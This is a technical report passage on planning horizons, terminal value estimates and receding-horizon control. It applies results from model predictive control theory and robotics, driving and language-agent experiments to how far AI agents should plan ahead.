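The estimate at a state must never exceed the best value available from the next step, counting that step's reward and the estimate at the state it leads to. An estimate that meets this condition at every step to the end never exceeds V\*. The job example breaks the condition because, four steps in, the estimate is 0.02 too high, and the only next step leads to a state where it is 0.02 too low.

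When the condition holds, moving the end of the plan one step later can't lower the plan's total. So each time the agent replans, the reward it has already earned plus the total of its new plan is at least as high as before. The first plan's total was at most ε below V\*, and the agent ends up with at least that total, so it loses at most ε over the whole task. In the example, that is 0.02 instead of 3.80, however long the task is. With an exact end value, the loss is zero, which agrees with the unrolled Bellman equation.

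Grüne and Rantzer need the condition only near the target, but then every plan must end in that region, which may take a long planning horizon. Their proof also relies on exact predictions.

One suitable estimate is the value of a policy that already works. If a fixed policy succeeds 40% of the time from some state, then following it for one more step leads to states where it succeeds 40% of the time on average, so the condition holds. Bertsekas calls this method rollout, because it simulates the policy forward from the end of the plan. Planning on top of the policy then does at least as well as the policy itself. However, ε becomes the gap between that policy and the best possible one. If the best policy would succeed 90% of the time, ε is at least 0.5, and the guarantee of matching the existing policy is more useful than that of coming within ε of the optimum.

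Another way is to compute the end cost by planning further ahead. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, add M further steps to the plan and multiply their cost by a weight. If the cost of an M-step plan falls at each step by at least half of that step's cost, then doubling the plan's cost gives an end cost that meets Grüne and Rantzer's condition near the target. A larger weight enlarges the region from which the controller provably reaches the target. The drawback is that a doubled cost can be up to twice the true one.

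### Lookahead as a step of Newton's method

The bounds so far grow in proportion to ε. Bertsekas is more optimistic, treating one-step planning as one step of Newton's method for solving the Bellman equation. Newton's method replaces the curve with its tangent at the current guess and solves for the tangent to get the next guess. When the current guess is close, the new error is roughly proportional to the square of the old one.

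The tangent arises because each fixed policy has a linear equation for its cost, and the Bellman curve follows the lowest of these lines at each point. Looking one step ahead from a guessed end cost selects the policy whose line touches the curve at that guess. Solving that line's equation gives the policy's true cost.

Bertsekas illustrates this with a one-dimensional system in which a control u moves the state from x to ax + bu at a cost of qx² + ru². With all four constants equal to 1, the lowest possible total cost from x is 1.618x². If the engineer uses x² as the end cost, which is 38% too low, one-step planning produces a controller whose true cost is 1.667x², only 3% above the optimum. With two-step planning, the true cost is 0.06% above the optimum. With no end cost, one-step planning never moves the system, because moving it adds to the cost immediately and reduces it only in later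 steps, so the total cost is infinite.

The squared error depends on choices that can vary smoothly. A slightly wrong end cost makes the controller push slightly too hard or too softly, and near the optimum a small deviation causes very little loss. An agent that chooses between a patch and a test can't deviate slightly. Its loss is zero while the errors stay below 0.15 and can jump to 0.3 beyond that. Bertsekas states that the Newton interpretation extends to problems with discrete choices, and a sufficiently accurate estimate does give a perfect policy there. But the accuracy required depends on the choice whose options are closest in value, and a long task may contain many close choices.

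A longer lookahead works with a wider range of estimates for the end value. Bertsekas notes that for problems with finitely many states and actions and a discount below 1, a long enough lookahead is optimal however bad the end value is. He concludes that the planning an agent does as it acts matters more than the training that produced its end value.

### End values on robots and a simulated truck

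Robotics experiments test the idea by running the same controller with and without an end value. Jordana, Kleff and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control*, had an industrial robot arm move back and forth between two targets with a rod fixed between them. The controller planned half a second ahead, without a discount. With no end value, the arm tried to pass under the rod and got stuck. With a learned one, it went over the top and reached the target. Its cost at first rose faster than the stuck arm's, because the detour took more speed and effort. An agent that writes a test before attempting a repair likewise does more work early to reach its goal later.

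Lowrey and colleagues found a similar trap in a simulated humanoid that starts on its back and earns more reward the higher it raises its body. With a short horizon and no end value, it quickly sat up but never found the sequence of movements that leads to standing. With a learned end value, it stood up consistently. The humanoid still raised itself from the floor when the researchers removed all the rewards inside the plan and had it plan 64 steps, about half a second, using only the value of the final state. Choosing one step at a time with the same value function worked badly, which fits the theory that an estimate too rough to follow directly can still be good enough at the end of a longer plan.

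*TACTIC* (Madan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot arm that must push through a maze of cylinders, touching them along its whole length. The arm plans eight steps, or 0.2 seconds, ahead. It reached the goal in 6 of 10 trials with a learned end value and in 2 of 10 without. If the end value had no effect, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about one time in six, so this result is weak evidence by itself. The set-up also departs from the exact theory, because the controller multiplies the end value by 0.1 and discounts costs by 0.98 per step, while the value function was trained with a discount of 0.99.

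The truck study by Hamze and colleagues is larger. They simulated a heavy truck on a three-lane highway with surrounding drivers who react to the truck, and ran each controller for 100 episodes. Each planning step covers 0.4 seconds. The cost function combines safety margins, collisions, speed and several smaller terms.

| Planning horizon N | Collisions, no end value | Cost per step, no end value | Collisions, learned end value | Cost per step, learned end value |
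|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 234,519 | 0% | 1,475 |
| 2 | 0% | 1,769 | 0% | 585 |
| 3 | 0% | 830 | 0% | 329 |
| 4 | 0% | 1,259 | 0% | 979 |
| 5 | 0% | 754 | 1% | 1,872 |

The end value clearly helps at N = 1. Without it, a truck that plans one step ahead keeps its speed until it is too close to the vehicle in front, then changes lanes without accounting for what is ahead in the new lane. The learned end value penalizes being close behind a slow vehicle, and adding it eliminates the collisions. Planning a second step ahead also eliminates them, so the end value and a longer horizon are partly substitutes.

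The comparison at longer horizons is less certain. Hamze and colleagues emphasise that planning three steps with the end value gave a lower cost than planning five steps without it (329 against 754). But costs varied so much between episodes that the gap is only about 1.7 standard errors, if the runs are independent. The three-step plan also took longer to compute, at 92 milliseconds per decision against 17.5 for the five-step plan, because the controller had to evaluate a neural network for every state in which a plan could end.

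With exact predictions, the guarantees for the learned end value would improve at every horizon. In the experiment, performance got worse after N = 3, partly because of a single collision at N = 5. Driving directly by the learned value function, without planning, had a cost of 551, which was lower than planning one or two steps with it. The planner assumes that other vehicles hold their acceleration and stay in their lanes, so a longer plan relies on more guesses about traffic.

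Rollout had the same weakness. Hamze and colleagues also computed end values by simulating a simple driving policy for another 10 or 20 steps. At N = 1, this reduced collisions from 86% to 39% with 10 steps and to 43% with 20. At every longer horizon, the 20-step version collided more often than the 10-step one. A policy's true value meets Grüne and Rantzer's condition, but a simulation in which traffic behaves too conveniently overestimates that value.

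A learned end value is also limited by its training data. Jordana and colleagues moved the rod into orientations not included in the value function's training. The arm still avoided hitting the rod, because the planner enforced that as a hard limit, but it no longer reliably found a way around it.

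## Planning short without an end value

Good end values are hard to obtain, so many controllers do without them. Each plan then minimises the costs of its own N steps and ignores the state in which it ends, as in the heated house. An agent that ranks segments only by their own rewards does the same. The theory of such controllers assumes that costs are never negative. Subtracting a reward from the highest reward possible in one step gives such a cost.

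An agent that plans only a few steps ahead, with no end value, can keep putting off necessary work. Suppose a broken build costs 1 for every step it stays broken, and the step that repairs it costs 11. An agent that plans ten steps ahead waits, because waiting through the whole plan costs 10. After one step it makes the same comparison and waits again, so its total cost grows without limit. With a plan length of N = 12, waiting costs 12 and the agent repairs the build immediately. How long the plan must be depends on how large the remaining cost is compared with the cost of the current step.

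### When a step's cost reflects the work remaining

Grüne and Rantzer turned this comparison into a guarantee. Like their result on end values, it assumes exact predictions and no discount. Their condition uses a constant c, which they write as γ (in this report, γ is the discount factor). From every state, and for every plan length from 2 to N, the best plan must cost at most c + 1 times as much as its first step. The best two-step plan must also cost at most c + 1 times as much as the cheapest single step.

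Let J\* be the lowest possible total cost, and J_N the total cost of a controller that plans N steps ahead and replans at every step. If the condition holds, then

$$\frac{J_N - J^*}{J^*} \;\le\; \frac{c^N}{(c+1)^{N-2} - c^N}$$

whenever the denominator is positive.

For example, let the cost of each step be the number of tests that still fail, and suppose the agent can always halve that number in one step. Starting from 40 failing tests, the total cost is at most 40 + 20 + 10 + … = 80, which is twice the current cost, so c = 1. With N = 5, the bound is 1/(8 − 1), or about 14%. If the agent can remove only a third of the failures at each step, c = 2, and with N = 10 the bound is 1,024/(6,561 − 1,024), or about 18%. If it can remove only an eleventh, c = 10, and there is no guarantee until N reaches 51.

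| c | Smallest N with a guarantee | Extra cost allowed at that N | N that guarantees at most 10% extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 376% | 12 |
| 10 | 51 | 1,488% | 76 |

The proof uses a bound on how fast the remaining cost shrinks over a plan. The first step accounts for at least 1/(c+1) of the plan's total cost, which leaves at most c/(c+1) for the rest. The same bounds apply to the remaining cost at each later step, so a long plan ends in a state with little cost remaining.

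After one step, the agent replans and looks one step further. Because the old plan ended where costs were small, the extra step adds little. Grüne and Rantzer show that it adds at most a fraction cᴺ/(c+1)ᴺ⁻² of the cost just incurred. With c = 1 and N = 5, that fraction is 1/8, so each step lowers the cost of the current plan by at least 7/8 of the cost incurred in that step. The first plan costs no more than J\*, because it covers only N steps. The total cost over the whole run is therefore at most 8/7 of J\*, which is the 14% bound given above.

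The condition has to hold only along the plans the controller computes, so an engineer can estimate c while the controller is running.

### How cautious the guarantee is

Real controllers often need much shorter plans than the theorem asks for. Grüne and Rantzer give the example of a state x that doubles at every step unless a control u pushes it back:

$$x' = 2x + u, \qquad \text{cost} = x^2 + u^2$$

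Their calculation requires N = 16 to guarantee a loss of at most 10%, but a controller with N = 3 has a total cost of 4.33x², only 2.3% more than the lowest possible cost of 4.24x². N = 2 fails because the controller pushes just hard enough to keep x where it is, so the total cost grows without limit.

*Analysis of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes with time varying control horizon* gives a sharper formula under a slightly stronger condition, which compares the remaining cost with the lowest possible cost of the current step instead of its planned cost. For c = 10, the smallest N drops from 51 to 27.

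No general guarantee can go lower than 27 under that condition. Grüne (2007), in *Analysis and design of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes*, showed how to construct a system in which any shorter plan fails. As with the broken build, the controller can always finish the task in one heavily penalized step, but it moves back and forth between two states forever because the best plan from each one starts with a step to the other.

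The horizon a controller needs depends on when the remaining cost falls as well as on its total. Grüne compared cost patterns that all total six times the cheapest current step. When the first step could cost three times that minimum and the cost then halved at every step, the controller needed a horizon of N = 11. When the first step cost at most 1.2 times the minimum and the cost then fell by a fifth at every step, N = 4 was enough. Slow, steady progress therefore needs a shorter horizon than fast progress with a high initial cost. By this measure, an agent that has to break a program's interfaces before it can improve them needs a longer plan than one that fixes small faults one by one, even if both jobs have the same total cost.

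### Scores that don't reflect it

A segment score can guide an agent, even without an end value, if it reflects how much work remains. Some common ways of scoring agents don't measure remaining work.

One is a flat cost of 1 for every step until the task is finished. With 11 steps left, the remaining cost is 11 times the current one. That makes c = 10, and the theorem requires N = 51, far past the end of the task. This is longer than necessary, but the plan does have to extend past the end. For any N up to 11, every plan costs N whether the agent works or idles, so the agent has no reason to work. Finishing the task lowers the plan's cost only once N reaches 12. Grüne's sharper calculation gives the same pattern, with a shortest sufficient plan of seven steps for a job that has six equally costly steps left.

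A reward given only at the end is worse, because no value of c satisfies the condition. An agent about to fail on its next step has a penalty of 0 now and 1 on the next step, and no multiple of 0 is as large as 1.

Even the number of failing tests may be a poor guide. If the last failing test takes 50 steps to fix, the cost stays at 1 for 50 steps and c is at least 49. The count is a useful guide only while it keeps falling at a reasonable rate.

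A crude fix is to count the cost of the plan's last step several times. In the example of the broken build, an agent with N = 2 that counts its second step 11 times compares 11 for repairing with 1 + 11 = 12 for waiting, and repairs the build. The multiplied cost is a simple end value, and like other end values it can be badly wrong. In one of Grüne's cases, counting the last step 3 times reduced the required N from 7 to 6, but counting it 25 times raised it to 9.

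### Plans that drift at the end

The next example keeps the doubling system but drops x² from the cost, so only pushing adds to it. Grüne's *Economic receding horizon control without terminal constraints* uses this example with x limited to between −0.5 and 0.5. The best policy brings x to zero and then stops pushing, so the lowest possible long-run average cost is 0.

The cost of a step no longer measures how far x is from zero. At x = 0.25 the controller can let x double to 0.5 at zero cost, but it must incur a cost on the next step to keep x within the limit. Grüne and Rantzer's condition therefore fails for every c.

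Starting from 0.5, the best five-step plan takes x through these values:

$$0.5 \to 0.27 \to 0.18 \to 0.18 \to 0.27 \to 0.5$$

The plan first pushes x towards zero, because a small x takes little effort to control. It then lets x drift back to the limit, because nothing after the fifth step counts. The plan's total cost is 0.70.

A controller that carries out all five steps returns x to 0.5 and repeats the cycle indefinitely, at a cost of 0.70 every five steps, or 0.141 per step. A controller that replans after every step never reaches the part of the plan where x drifts. It brings x down to about 0.047 and holds it there at an average cost of 0.002.

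| Planning horizon N | Average cost, replanning every step | Average cost, whole plan carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.194 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.141 |

Both columns follow from exact formulas:

$$\text{replanning: } \left(\frac{1.5\cdot 2^N}{4^N+2}\right)^{2} \qquad\qquad \text{whole plan: } \frac{0.75}{N}\cdot\frac{2^N-1}{2^N+1}$$

For long plans, each step added to N cuts the cost with replanning to about a quarter of its previous value. The cost of carrying out whole plans falls only in proportion to 1/N, because each plan has a cost of nearly 0.75 however long it is. Loosening the limit on x so that it can range between −1 and 1 makes every figure in the table four times as high.

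The shape of the plan illustrates the turnpike property. An optimal long plan moves to the best steady state, stays near it and leaves towards the end, much as a driver on a long journey joins the motorway early and leaves it near the destination. Grüne proves that the number of steps spent away from the steady state has an upper bound that doesn't depend on N. In the example, for any plan of seven or more steps that starts at 0.5, only the first three and last three values of x are more than 0.1 from zero.

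The proof also shows why the drift happens. Grüne adds λ(x) − λ(x′) to the cost of each step, where λ is a function of the state. Over a whole plan the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only λ at the start and at the end. In this example λ(x) = −x²/2 works, and the adjusted cost of a step is always at least five-sixths of x², so it does reflect the distance from zero. Minimising the original cost is the same as minimising the adjusted cost plus λ at the end of the plan. That end value, −x²/2, is harmful because it rewards finishing far from zero.

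Replanning can remove the drift only if the plan contains a reason to push, which here is the limit on x. *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs* (Grüne and Zanon, 2024) considers the same system without the limit. For every N, the optimal plan is then to do nothing, so x doubles at every step forever, and neither replanning nor a longer horizon helps.

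They show that adding any end cost of the form ax², with a above zero, fixes this if the plan is long enough. The lowest cost of bringing x to rest is 3x². With a = 0.1, which is thirty times too low, a three-step plan is enough to stop x from growing, and a five-step plan brings the total cost within 0.3% of the optimum.

### How much of each plan to carry out

A controller can also carry out part of each plan. In the drift example with N = 5 and the limit at 0.5, the average cost rises steeply with the commitment length:

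| Steps carried out before replanning | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.141 |

Dropping only the last step of each plan cuts the cost by two-thirds.

The end of a plan can also cause trouble when the cost does reflect the remaining work. With cost x² + u² and N = 3, the best plan from x = 1 goes to 0.5, stays there for a step and then drifts back to 1. A controller that replans after every step has a total cost of 4.33, and one that replans after every two steps has a total cost of 5. A controller that carries out all three steps before replanning returns to 1 each time and never finishes. Carrying out whole plans matches the 4.33 only when N is 5.

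The worst-case guarantees give a different picture. Let m be the commitment length and let q = c/(c+1), the largest share of a plan's cost that can remain after one step. Rearranging the formula in *Analysis of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes with time varying control horizon* gives a simple test. The controller is certain to reach its target if

$$q^m + q^{N-m} < 1$$

and its total cost is then at most J\*/α, where

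$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{q^N}{(1-q^m)(1-q^{N-m})}$$

For c = 10, the test requires N = 27 if the controller replans at every step, but only N = 15 if it carries out about half of each plan before replanning. At N = 27, the total cost is guaranteed to be at most about 12 times the optimum if the controller replans at every step, and at most about 17% above the optimum if it carries out 13 steps of each plan before replanning.

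The two terms measure different risks. The term qᵐ shrinks as the controller carries out more of a plan before it can change course. Committing to more steps this way prevents it from going back and forth forever. The term qᴺ⁻ᵐ shrinks as the controller leaves more of the plan's end unused. Committing to about half the plan balances the two terms. If the controller carries out the whole plan, the second term equals 1 and the test fails for every N.

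Segments of agent work vary in length, so m can change from one plan to the next. The guarantee still holds if every length the controller might use passes the test by itself. With c = 10 and N = 27, any mixture of commitments from 1 to 26 steps is safe.

A longer commitment can have a stronger guarantee without the controller performing better. Pannek and Worthmann (2011), in *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints*, give an example with two state variables and N = 3. From some starting points, the cost of the plan doesn't fall after the first step, so a test that requires progress at every step fails. Over two steps, the cost falls from every starting point they tried. The controller replans at every step in both cases, and only the test differs. Some of the apparent advantage of a longer commitment therefore comes from allowing uneven progress.

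These formulas also assume exact predictions, so they omit the benefit of correcting prediction errors through frequent replanning. To keep that benefit, Pannek and Worthmann look for conditions under which a controller can return to frequent replanning without losing its guarantee.

### What this means at the end of a segment

An agent that keeps the best-scoring segment and continues from its end carries out every plan in full, so its commitment length equals its planning horizon, as in the worst column of the drift table.

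If the score covers only what happens inside the segment, the agent has no reason to leave things in good order. It might spend most of the token budget on a small improvement, or leave debugging code and half-finished edits in the files. In the next segment, the agent then has to work with fewer tokens or clean up the files, just as the next plan has to bring x back from the limit.

The drift example suggests scoring longer drafts but keeping only the first part of each. This uses more tokens, since the agent discards some of what it writes. If a draft continues past a tool call, the agent also has to guess the tool's reply.

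The comparison with language agents is limited because an exact optimiser considers every plan, so it is sure to find one that drifts. A language agent that chooses among a few candidate plans will end in a bad state only if one of those plans happens to earn more reward by doing so.

Most agent tasks also end. In the last segment, using up the budget may be the right choice, and a plan that covers the entire task is optimal, including its drift. Even so, short plans can perform badly on a finite task with many segments. In a 100-step version of the drift example, the lowest possible cost is 0.75. Replanning every step with N = 5 gives a cost of 0.95, while carrying out 20 five-step plans in full gives 14.1.

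A more basic difference is that a task may have no steady state. An agent that repairs a bug moves from diagnosis to repair to testing, and none of these is a state worth returning to. The turnpike results are of little use for such a task. They better fit an agent with a continuing job, such as keeping a server running or maintaining a large program, where the agent should stay near a state in which the system is tidy and working.

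### When a longer horizon makes things worse

Every extra step of planning helps in the drift example, but that isn't always so. Cai, Li and colleagues, in *On Infinite Time Performance of Nonlinear Model Predictive Controllers*, describe a result from Di Palma and Magni's *On optimality of nonlinear model predictive control* (2007) as a counterexample to the intuition that a longer horizon must improve performance.

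A variation on the patch-or-test choice shows how this can happen. Suppose the rewards for each opening arrive over three steps, and that the agent can't switch once it has started:

| Opening | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a test | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Patch the symptom | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |

An agent with N = 1 compares 0.3 for the test with 0.2 for the patch and writes the test, which is the right choice, but by luck. With N = 2, it compares 0.3 with 0.7 and patches, because its plan now includes the patch's misleading second reward but still stops before the test's third. With N = 3, the plan includes that third reward, and the agent writes the test again.

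Without an end value, the simulated truck's cost was higher at N = 4 than at N = 3. This may be the same effect, although chance could explain the difference.

Under the controllability condition in *Analysis of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes with time varying control horizon*, the guaranteed cost approaches the optimum as N grows, for any fixed commitment length. Reversals can still occur at particular horizons, but they must therefore shrink towards zero. This result again assumes that the controller predicts exactly where each plan leads.

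## Looking further ahead with an imperfect model

The results so far assume that the agent can predict exactly where each plan leads. To plan past its next tool call, a language agent needs a simulator (a model that predicts the result of each action), and simulators make mistakes. Looking further ahead makes the agent rely less on the end value and more on the simulator. For example, the simulated truck's longer plans relied on more guesses about traffic.

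### A bound with both kinds of error

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, give a bound on the loss that includes both errors:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma^N}\Big[\, R_{\max}\,\varepsilon_m \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} t\,\gamma^t \;+\; N\gamma^N \varepsilon_m V_{\max} \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon_p}{2} \;+\; \gamma^N \varepsilon \,\Big]$$

- γᴺε is the error in the end value, which shrinks as the plan gets longer.
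- ε_m is the simulator's error over one step, the largest gap between the probability it gives to any outcome and the true probability. These gaps can add up, so a prediction t steps ahead can be off by tε_m. The sum over t covers the effect on rewards inside the plan, each at most R_max. The term Nγᴺε_mV_max covers the effect on the state where the plan ends, whose estimated value is at most V_max.
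- ε_p is the search error, which is how far the chosen plan falls short of the best one according to the planner's own simulator. It is zero if the planner compares every plan, but it can be large for an agent that compares only four.

With an exact simulator and a perfect search, this becomes the formula from Lowrey and colleagues. Both formulas hold only if the agent carries out each plan in full, but the controller in the paper replans at every step.

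The bound also contains less of a trade-off than it seems to. If V_max is R_max/(1−γ), the most that any state could be worth, the two simulator terms add up to 2γε_mV_max/(1−γ) for every N. A longer plan accumulates more simulator error, but the agent makes fewer plans, and the two effects cancel exactly.

The trade-off appears when the agent replans at every step. Each choice then relies on a prediction N steps long, and the agent makes just as many choices as before. The same argument gives a bound with 1 − γ in place of 1 − γᴺ. For γ = 0.99 and a perfect search, the bounds are:

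| Planning horizon N | Whole plan carried out: value error | Whole plan carried out: simulator error | Replanning every step: value error | Replanning every step: simulator error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 198 | 198 | 198 |
| 5 | 38.8 | 198 | 190 | 970 |
| 20 | 9.0 | 198 | 164 | 3,605 |

*Value errors are multiples of ε, and simulator errors are multiples of ε_mV_max.*

The bound for replanning is too pessimistic for very long plans. An agent that always plans to the end follows the best policy for its simulator, so the 198 limit also applies to it.

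Sikchi and colleagues conclude that lookahead helps when the end value is less accurate than the simulator. Their baseline is an agent that looks one step ahead with exact predictions, for which the bound is 198ε. An agent that carries out whole plans with N = 5 has a lower bound as long as ε_mV_max is below 0.8ε. For example, if the end value can be wrong by 5% of V_max, the simulator's error per step must be below 4%.

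These numbers are hard to apply to a language agent because ε_m is the largest error in any state and weights all differences equally. If a tool always gives the same reply and the simulator predicts a different one, ε_m is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, whether the mistake is a wrong date on a web page or a missing checkout button.

### Rougher models need shorter plans

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, give a clearer reason to plan less far ahead with a rough model. Their planner knows the rewards but has no end value, and it learns how the environment behaves from n samples of each action in each state. It plans with a discount factor γ that may be lower than γ_eval, the one used to judge the result. Writing h = 1/(1−γ) for the soft limit on foresight, they show that with high probability

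$$\text{loss} \;\le\; R_{\max}\Big[\, \frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}} - h + 2\eta h^2 \,\Big]$$

Here η measures the model's error and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. A larger h counts more of the later rewards, which lowers the bound in proportion to h. But it also gives model errors more influence, which raises the bound in proportion to h².

If η stays fixed, the bound is lowest at h = 1/(4η). An error of η = 0.01 gives a best horizon of 25 steps, and η = 0.005 gives 50. Four times as much data halves η and so doubles the best horizon, up to the limit set by γ_eval. η actually rises slowly with h, because a planner that looks further ahead has more policies that could look best under some model, and this favours even shorter plans. Jiang and colleagues compare the problem to overfitting, in which a flexible statistical model fits the noise in a small sample. In their simulations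 on small random problems, the best horizon grew with the amount of data.

The bound is loose: with γ_eval = 0.99 and η = 0.005, its lowest value is 75R_max, while the largest possible loss is 100R_max. It therefore supports the direction of the effect but isn't precise enough for choosing a horizon. It also assumes that the planner ignores later rewards. With a good end value, the planner can use shorter plans and still account for those rewards.

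### What step scores can and can't do

Wang and colleagues, who ran the forced-first-link experiment, argue that language agents fail on long tasks because they choose each step by a local score. They think agents need explicit lookahead and that better reasoning about single steps can't fix the problem.

Their theory starts from any score that ranks one action above another. Suppose a score ranks the patch above the test. One can then construct a task in which the patch leads to no reward and the test leads to a reward of M on the next step. An agent that follows the score gets 0, however large M is.

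Keeping more candidates doesn't help in the worst case. A beam search that keeps eight partial plans drops the test if nine useless actions score higher. But an agent that simulates one more step before choosing will find the reward M and write the test.

Longer lookahead fails in the same way when the reward comes just after the plan ends. For an agent that counts the next k rewards and has no end value, Wang and colleagues construct tasks in which the loss is at least

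$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor \frac{T-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Each task is a chain of choices between a branch that pays R_max after k + 1 steps and one that pays nothing. Both look worthless over k steps, and the local score breaks the tie in favour of the wrong one. With T = 100, an agent that counts five rewards ahead loses 16R_max, and one that counts ten ahead loses 9R_max. An accurate end value would break the ties correctly.

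These proofs support a narrower conclusion than the paper draws, because they don't show that choosing one step at a time must fail. Each proof constructs a task on which a previously fixed score fails, so the score carries no information about the future. But if a step's score is its reward plus V\* of the next state, the Bellman equation guarantees that always picking the highest score is optimal. An agent needs information about the future, but it can get it from lookahead, a good end value or training.

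### Four strategies on a graph of facts

The database of facts in the experiments was a knowledge graph, in which links lead, for example, from a film to its director and on to the director's birthplace. Wang and colleagues gave the agent a part of the graph that always contained a path to the answer. The agent could see exactly where each link led, so the simulator had no error. They compared four strategies:

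- Single step takes the link with the highest score.
- Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores.
- Lookahead follows each candidate link for two steps, always taking the highest-scoring link, and adds up the scores.
- FLARE, their own planner, runs 16 simulations of up to three steps before each move. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more simulations on promising branches. A language model compares the simulated paths and scores them, and FLARE credits those scores to the links that led there. It then follows the best link and plans again.

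| | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |
| Accuracy on CWQ | 59.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% | 71.8% |
| Accuracy on WebQSP | 78.2% | 81.8% | 84.7% | 89.9% |
| Accuracy on GrailQA | 76.5% | 79.0% | 81.6% | 87.8% |

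*CWQ, WebQSP and GrailQA are sets of questions. Accuracies are averages over four language models and two agent frameworks.*

The best evidence for lookahead is the comparison with the single-step method, because both use the same scores. Looking two steps ahead raised average accuracy by 5.1 to 6.7 percentage points. FLARE gained another 5.2 to 6.2 points. It searches deeper and more widely than lookahead and has a language model judge whole paths instead of adding up step scores, so it is unclear which change was responsible for the gain.

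The trap figures are harder to interpret because traps are by definition among the highest-scoring links, so single step is especially likely to pick them. Forcing an agent into a trap also guarantees failure whenever the trap makes the answer unreachable.

The trap rates also do not match the accuracies. Beam search chose traps more often than single step but answered more questions correctly. On GrailQA, with one of the two frameworks, it also beat lookahead for all four models.

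On WebQSP, the single-step method chose a trap 51.8% of the time and recovered from only 6.1% of first errors. If those rates applied to every question, its accuracy couldn't exceed about 51%, but its lowest accuracy on WebQSP was 73.8%. The trap rates may therefore come from a harder subset of questions, or the models may have produced some correct answers without finding them in the graph.

Search error clearly reduced accuracy even though the simulator was exact. FLARE searches at most eight links in each state. Without this limit, the same number of simulations was spread over more links, and average accuracy fell from 74.9% to 69.5%. Recovering the lost accuracy without the limit took 61,000 tokens, compared with 21,000 with it.

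### A trained policy without search

Wang and colleagues also used ALFWorld, a text simulator of household tasks such as finding a mug, washing it and putting it on a shelf. They tested each method on 200 tasks.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no lookahead | 61.3% |
| Beam search | 66.7% |
| Tree search, whole plan carried out | 73.5% |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning, no search | 77.4% |
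| FLARE, replanning every step | 77.8% |

FLARE's lead over the ordinary agent is about 3.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But its lead over the trained policy is 0.4 points, less than one task. The trained policy reasons in writing before it acts, which the paper counts as partial lookahead, but it doesn't search. An agent trained on whole tasks can apparently learn which steps lead to success and choose well without simulating the alternatives.

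This weakens the claim that choosing step by step itself causes failure. The agents that failed may have done so because their step scores contained too little information about the future.

The comparison between the two tree searches tests whether replanning helps. FLARE's 4.3-point lead over the version that carries out whole plans is only about one standard error, so it is weak evidence for replanning.

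### Predicting web pages

Some actions on real websites, such as placing an order, can't be undone. So Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built WebDreamer, an agent that uses a language model to simulate actions before taking one. For each candidate action, the model briefly describes how the page would change. A language model then rates the imagined result as complete, on track or incorrect, and the agent takes the action with the highest average rating.

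Looking one step ahead with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the simulator raised success on 100 live-website tasks from 26% to 37%. On VisualWebArena, a set of test websites that researchers can reset, it raised success from 17.6% to 23.6%. A search that actually visited the pages and backtracked reached 26.2% there but took about four times as long.

The quality of the simulator mattered. When Gu and colleagues used a small untrained model to predict the pages, success on VisualWebArena was 17.2%, slightly below the agent without lookahead. After they trained the same model on 3.1 million web interactions, success rose to 21.9%.

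On the live websites, Gu and colleagues tried simulations of one, two and three steps. One step worked best, though the longer simulations still did better than none. To simulate a second step, the model has to propose an action on a page it has only predicted, and it often proposed useful-looking actions that the page didn't offer. All the candidates then seemed to lead towards success, so the ratings no longer distinguished them.

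In this case, the simulator's error per step grew as the model moved further from a real page, whereas the bound assumes a fixed error per step. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in computer-use tasks. Language models identified the next state well, but their performance fell rapidly when they had to plan a whole procedure.

More recent results with one-step lookahead vary by environment. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) tested two trained simulators on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The better one raised the success rate from 14.5% to 25.5% for a small Qwen model and from 19.0% to 26.5% for GPT-4o. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), the best simulator improved the agent's results on ScienceWorld, a text game about experiments, but on ALFWorld the agent did the same or worse with it than without a simulator.

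### Foresight or a reminder

A simulator might help an agent for reasons unrelated to accurate prediction. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested this in ALFWorld. They used an exact planner to find the best of four candidate actions at each of 1,590 decisions. A language model rated each candidate after reading a note about it, and only the note changed between conditions.

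| Note about each candidate | Llama 8B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| The model's prediction for a different candidate | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| What would really happen next | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

*Share of decisions in which the model chose a best action.*

One step of true lookahead added 8 to 11 points, while the models' own predictions did not help. The predictions did affect the models' choices, which got worse when the predictions were for the wrong candidate.

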